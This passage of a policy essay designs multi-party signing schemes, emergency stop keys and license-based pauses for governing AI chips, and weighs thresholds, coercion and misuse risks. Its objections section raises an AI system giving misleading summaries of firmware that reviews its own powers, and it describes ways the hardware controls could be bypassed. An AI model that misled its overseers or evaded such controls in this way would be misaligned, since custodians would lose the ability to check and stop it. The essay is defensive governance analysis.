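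| Independence | Outside volunteers, though staff control the building | One chain of command | Several countries or organizations |
| Judging the request | Is it from Verisign? | Is the order genuine? | Is it a good idea? |
| Cost of refusal | None for weeks, then failed lookups | A failed response to an attack | Depends on what happens without a signature |

IANA requires the DNS root operator to be able to hold a ceremony on 30 days' notice. That is fast enough for a key that the operator normally uses four times a year. If an AI developer needed ten approvals a week, with a separate ceremony for each, its custodians would have to meet 130 times as often and would probably start to skim the requests.

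Missile crews can act within minutes because they are always on duty with their equipment ready and don't have to decide whether an order is wise. People who approve an AI system's actions have to judge whether those actions are wise, so copying the crews' speed would defeat the purpose of requiring approval. A crew is a better model for an emergency stop, where a quick, rough judgment may be good enough.

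The DNS root's key ceremonies can be public because nearly everything signed in them will soon be published. A request to release model weights may contain trade secrets, and the safety tests may describe how to make a weapon. But if the rules were secret, chip owners would have no reason to trust them. Davidad accepts some confidential test data but wants no hidden means of shutting down an owner's chips. The custodians could publish every rule in full but, for a confidential request, publish only its hash, the type of approval and the names of the organizations that signed.

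Military custodians must all obey the same government to carry out its orders. The same arrangement for AI chips in many countries would give one government control over everyone's computing. The DNS volunteers are more independent, but the building's staff can bypass them by force. Custodians of AI keys should therefore keep their keys in places that no single organization controls.

The harm caused by refusing to sign depends on what happens by default. If an AI system may not act without a signature, a refusal usually only causes a delay. But if chips stop working without a new signature, anyone who can block that signature can threaten the whole industry.

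### One design with four powers

Suppose a group of countries sets up a joint authority for flexHEG chips. It could give each of four separate groups of custodians a single power, instead of having one key that can do everything. The thresholds and delays below are only illustrative. The probabilities again assume that each custodian independently has a 5 percent chance of being dishonest and a 10 percent chance of being unavailable.

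| Power | Threshold | Delay | Verification | Chance of misuse | Chance of unavailability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline root | 5 of 7 | 30 days | Public ceremony; each custodian checks the new list of keys | 0.000006 | 0.026 |
| Routine rule updates | 4 of 7 | 7 days | Each custodian builds and tests the firmware separately | 0.00019 | 0.0027 |
| Approval of single acts | 3 of 5, and no refusals | 24 hours | Each reviewer reads the request on separate equipment | 0.0012 | 0.0086 |
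| Emergency stop | 2 of 7 | None | Officers confirm the alarm with its source; others review the stop afterwards | 0.044 | 0.000006 |

The offline root signs only the list of keys and thresholds for the other groups. The chips must enforce this restriction, unlike DNS resolvers, which would accept other data signed by the KSK. A corrupt root quorum could still appoint its own people to every group, so the root needs a high threshold and a long delay. Adding a key should take the full 30 days, but removing a stolen one could take effect immediately.

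For routine updates, seven organizations each compile the firmware from its public source code and compare the result with the file they are about to sign. They also run the firmware on their own chips to see whether it blocks what it should and lets ordinary work continue. During the seven-day delay, chip owners can run the same checks and raise objections. The chips have to enforce the delay, as with a time lock.

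Approval of a single act might begin with a developer who wants to copy a new model's weights to another company's data center.

1. The developer submits a request in a fixed format that names the model, the receiving chips, the purpose and an expiry date.
2. Reviewers get the safety test results directly from the testers, so the developer cannot alter them on the way.
3. Three reviewers sign, and nobody refuses.
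4. After 24 hours without an objection, the chips decrypt the weights for the named destination only.

A single refusal stops the request, so the developer cannot keep asking until three reviewers agree. But there is a 23 percent chance that at least one of the five reviewers is dishonest and could block good requests. That is tolerable if a blocked request can go to a new panel with the reasons attached.

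Two of seven duty officers can stop the chips immediately, for up to 24 hours. Extending the stop takes four of the seven organizations that approve rule updates. These organizations could also prepare for emergencies by signing several stricter sets of rules in advance, as ceremony 62 produced signatures for four possible courses of action. Two officers could then choose a set that, for example, halts large training runs without affecting hospitals and other users. This would allow rule changes within Davidad's ten minutes without a meeting each time.

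None of these groups can sign the everyday licenses by hand. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 off-switch circuits each and two licenses per circuit per day, which makes two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 every second. An automatic service has to sign them, and it would be exposed to the same kind of attack as Binance's signer. The service should therefore be able to extend the current rules by only a day or so, and not change them. If several machines share its key, each should check for a stop order before it helps to sign.

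Petrie would also build the public keys for checking licenses permanently into the chip. This makes the keys hard to tamper with, but nobody can replace a stolen or broken key on chips already in use. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from one theft. The main version of the design uses ECDSA, and it is unclear whether the weaknesses announced in December 2026 affect that algorithm. Petrie proposes adding circuits that rely on other algorithms, or on none.

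### Separate thresholds for stopping and authorizing

Withholding a license also stops a chip. Petrie chose this method because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a shielded chip in an unknown place. But it ties the threshold for stopping chips to the threshold for licensing them. If licenses need five of seven signatures, any three custodians can stop every chip by refusing to sign.

Aarne and Petrie suggest the opposite extreme for some licenses. A signature from any one of several major states would keep a chip running, so it would be disabled only if all of them refused to sign. That protects owners from abuse, but in an emergency a single state could keep dangerous systems running.

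The proposal also requires all approvers to sign a new set of rules, but lets a majority extend the current rules when the approvers disagree. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. But if an extension needs signatures from two of three states, two of them can refuse to sign and make demands of the third.

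A separate stop key avoids this connection between the thresholds, so stopping can require fewer people than authorizing. A lower threshold makes sense for stopping because a mistaken stop usually wastes hours of work, while a mistaken approval may be impossible to undo. A smaller group can also respond faster. If each of seven officers has a 50 percent chance of answering an alarm within ten minutes, there is a 94 percent chance that at least two will answer in that time, but only a 23 percent chance that at least five will.

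The drawback of the low threshold is the 4.4 percent chance of misuse in the table. A company could bribe two officers to halt a competitor's training run, or a hostile state could stop the AI systems that defend a network just before attacking it. Whether the lower threshold is worth this risk depends on how much damage a legitimate stop prevents and how much a malicious one causes. Suppose a real emergency has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and dishonest officers would always use their power once. A threshold of two is then better than five if a successful stop prevents more than about six times the damage that a malicious one causes.

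The rules should limit what a malicious stop can do. The 24-hour expiry helps only if the same two officers cannot issue another stop the next day. The two officers should also come from different countries and work for different employers. After a stop, the root custodians can remove an officer who cannot justify it.

A chip that cannot receive a stop order keeps running until its license expires, so longer licenses delay the stop. With three-day licenses and evenly spread renewals, such a chip would run for another day and a half on average. Petrie recommends licenses that last long enough, perhaps days, for operators to repair a broken connection. With ten-minute licenses, even a short network failure would stop the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which also proposes using license renewals as a "pause button", warns that forged licenses would keep chips running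 after a pause.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran on 23 July 2026, would give a single government department the power to stop AI systems. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). The Department of Homeland Security could intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*).

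Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill had not passed by late November, and he wanted Congress to approve it before its term ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Under the bill, an order to shut a model down does not give the department power to approve one. But a single department can make a mistake or come under political pressure, so a second institution could confirm the order within a day without delaying the first response.

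### Objections

Custodians may not understand what they sign. Firmware can be many thousands of lines long, so they will be tempted to let an AI system summarize it. If they all use the same system, they depend on a single source, as Bybit's signers did when they relied on one falsified screen. The danger is greatest if the summary comes from the AI system whose powers are under review. Custodians can use models from different developers and investigate when the summaries disagree, but models with similar training may miss the same problems.

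It is safer to make most requests short enough to read without a summary. A change to one number within a fixed range, which Petrie and Aarne would allow with fewer signatures, could fit on one line. For larger changes, tests on real chips and machine-checked proofs provide evidence that doesn't depend on a summary, but somebody still has to read the specification and decide whether its requirements are right.

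States may also coerce custodians who live or work within their reach. Spreading custodians across countries helps, which for the emergency stop means having at most one officer per country. Delays help too, because a coerced signature can do little until the other custodians have had time to object. The emergency stop has no delay, so a government that coerced two officers would succeed at first. The remaining protection is that the stop soon expires.

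These measures are less effective when the custodians are governments. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because otherwise the others could combine against them, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only one country uses. If enough states hold vetoes, the rules can be only as strict as the least cautious state will accept.

The quorum itself could also have too much power. If it can set rules for most of the world's AI chips, it could use those rules to censor opponents or protect its own industry. Dividing the key among more people does not solve this if they share the same interests. Aarne and Petrie suggest a fallback set of rules that works like a bill of rights and always permits small computations. They would also keep the controls out of personal devices and limit any agreement to threats to international security.

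Another option is a ratchet that only allows rules to become more permissive. It protects owners from ever stricter demands, but it would be useless if people discovered a new danger after the chips were in service. Ansari doubts that many states would accept a remote off-switch controlled by another country, and notes that nobody has produced a detailed design for sharing this power among several countries.

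Someone may also bypass the hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. Better algorithms could make dangerous models possible on fewer chips, below the rules' limits. A flaw in the guarantee processor's firmware could unlock a very large number of chips at once.

Aarne and Petrie describe an especially bad version of this, in which a state secretly finds a way around the rules and then withholds its signature from every update, so that its rivals' chips remain restricted while its own do not. They think agreements based on verification alone would probably be more stable, because the other states can respond as soon as they detect cheating. Under such an agreement, the chips report what they have done but block nothing, so custodians have much less power to misuse. Software could in theory prove the same things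 without special hardware, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls current methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

Ansari argues that the hardware should make tampering visible to inspectors, as seals and cameras do at nuclear sites, but need not be impossible to break. This standard is reasonable for enforcing rules about large data centers, where a cheater would have to alter thousands of chips. It is too low for protecting model weights, because a thief needs to extract them from only one chip.

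The last objection is that a valid signature does not make an act safe. Three honest reviewers can approve a release after the model passes every test, and it may still do something nobody tested for. Aarne and Petrie add that whether a computation is harmful often depends on what people do with the result, which a chip cannot detect. An approval should therefore cover a named act for a limited time, and somebody should watch what happens afterwards and be able to call for a stop.

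That works for ongoing acts, such as running a model or training a larger one, but not for weights that have left the protected chips, because copies can run on hardware that doesn't check signatures. The authority should therefore first approve running a model on protected chips, where it can still withdraw approval, and require a separate, stricter approval before anyone can take the weights out.
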